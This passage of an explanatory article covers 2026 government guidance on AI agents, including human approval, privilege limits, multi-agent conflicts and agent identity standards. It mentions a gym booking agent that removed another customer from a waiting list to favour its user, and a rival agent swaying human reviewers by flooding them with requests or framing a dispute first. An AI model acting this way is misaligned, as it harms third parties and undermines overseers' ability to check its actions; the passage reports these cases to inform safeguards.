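If the Go and Rust agents stop and ask the retailer which language it wants, one email settles the conflict. But people are slow, and IMDA accepts that they can't watch everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advises organisations to track how often and how quickly reviewers respond, because people tend to approve whatever a machine proposes. A rival could exploit that tendency by overwhelming the reviewer with requests or by giving its account of a dispute first.

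The person also has to answer to both sides. The gym assistant could have asked its user before removing the other customer from the waiting list, but the user stood to gain, so the gym's manager would have been the right person to ask.

### What governments and standards bodies have issued

Official guidance in 2026 relies mostly on limiting what agents can do and tracking their identities. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers risks from excessive privileges, poor configuration, agents' behaviour, system structure and unclear accountability. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In a summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them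 to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight.

This advice mainly protects an organisation from its own agents. GovTech Review reports that the Australian agency, in its reminder after the gym incident, treated it as a case of an agent achieving its task in a way the user hadn't intended. That is fair, but it leaves out the customer who lost a place, which could also have happened with the user's full approval.

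Australia and Singapore have gone further on agents with different owners. The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues focuses on agents that operate across organisational boundaries. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, which presents that research to Australian businesses, advises anyone whose agent deals with unknown parties to assume it might meet attacks, manipulation or incompatible systems. It also recommends limiting such agents' access inside the organisation and using agreed standards for connecting. Singapore's framework, first issued in January, already recognised that agents working in parallel may compete and take conflicting actions, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*. The May version added a section on multi-agent risks.

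Technical standards are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced in February that it was researching how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a NIST centre also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. In an open network, reputation scores, penalties and reliable logs all depend on verifiable identities. Without them, the owner of a banned agent can send it back under another name.
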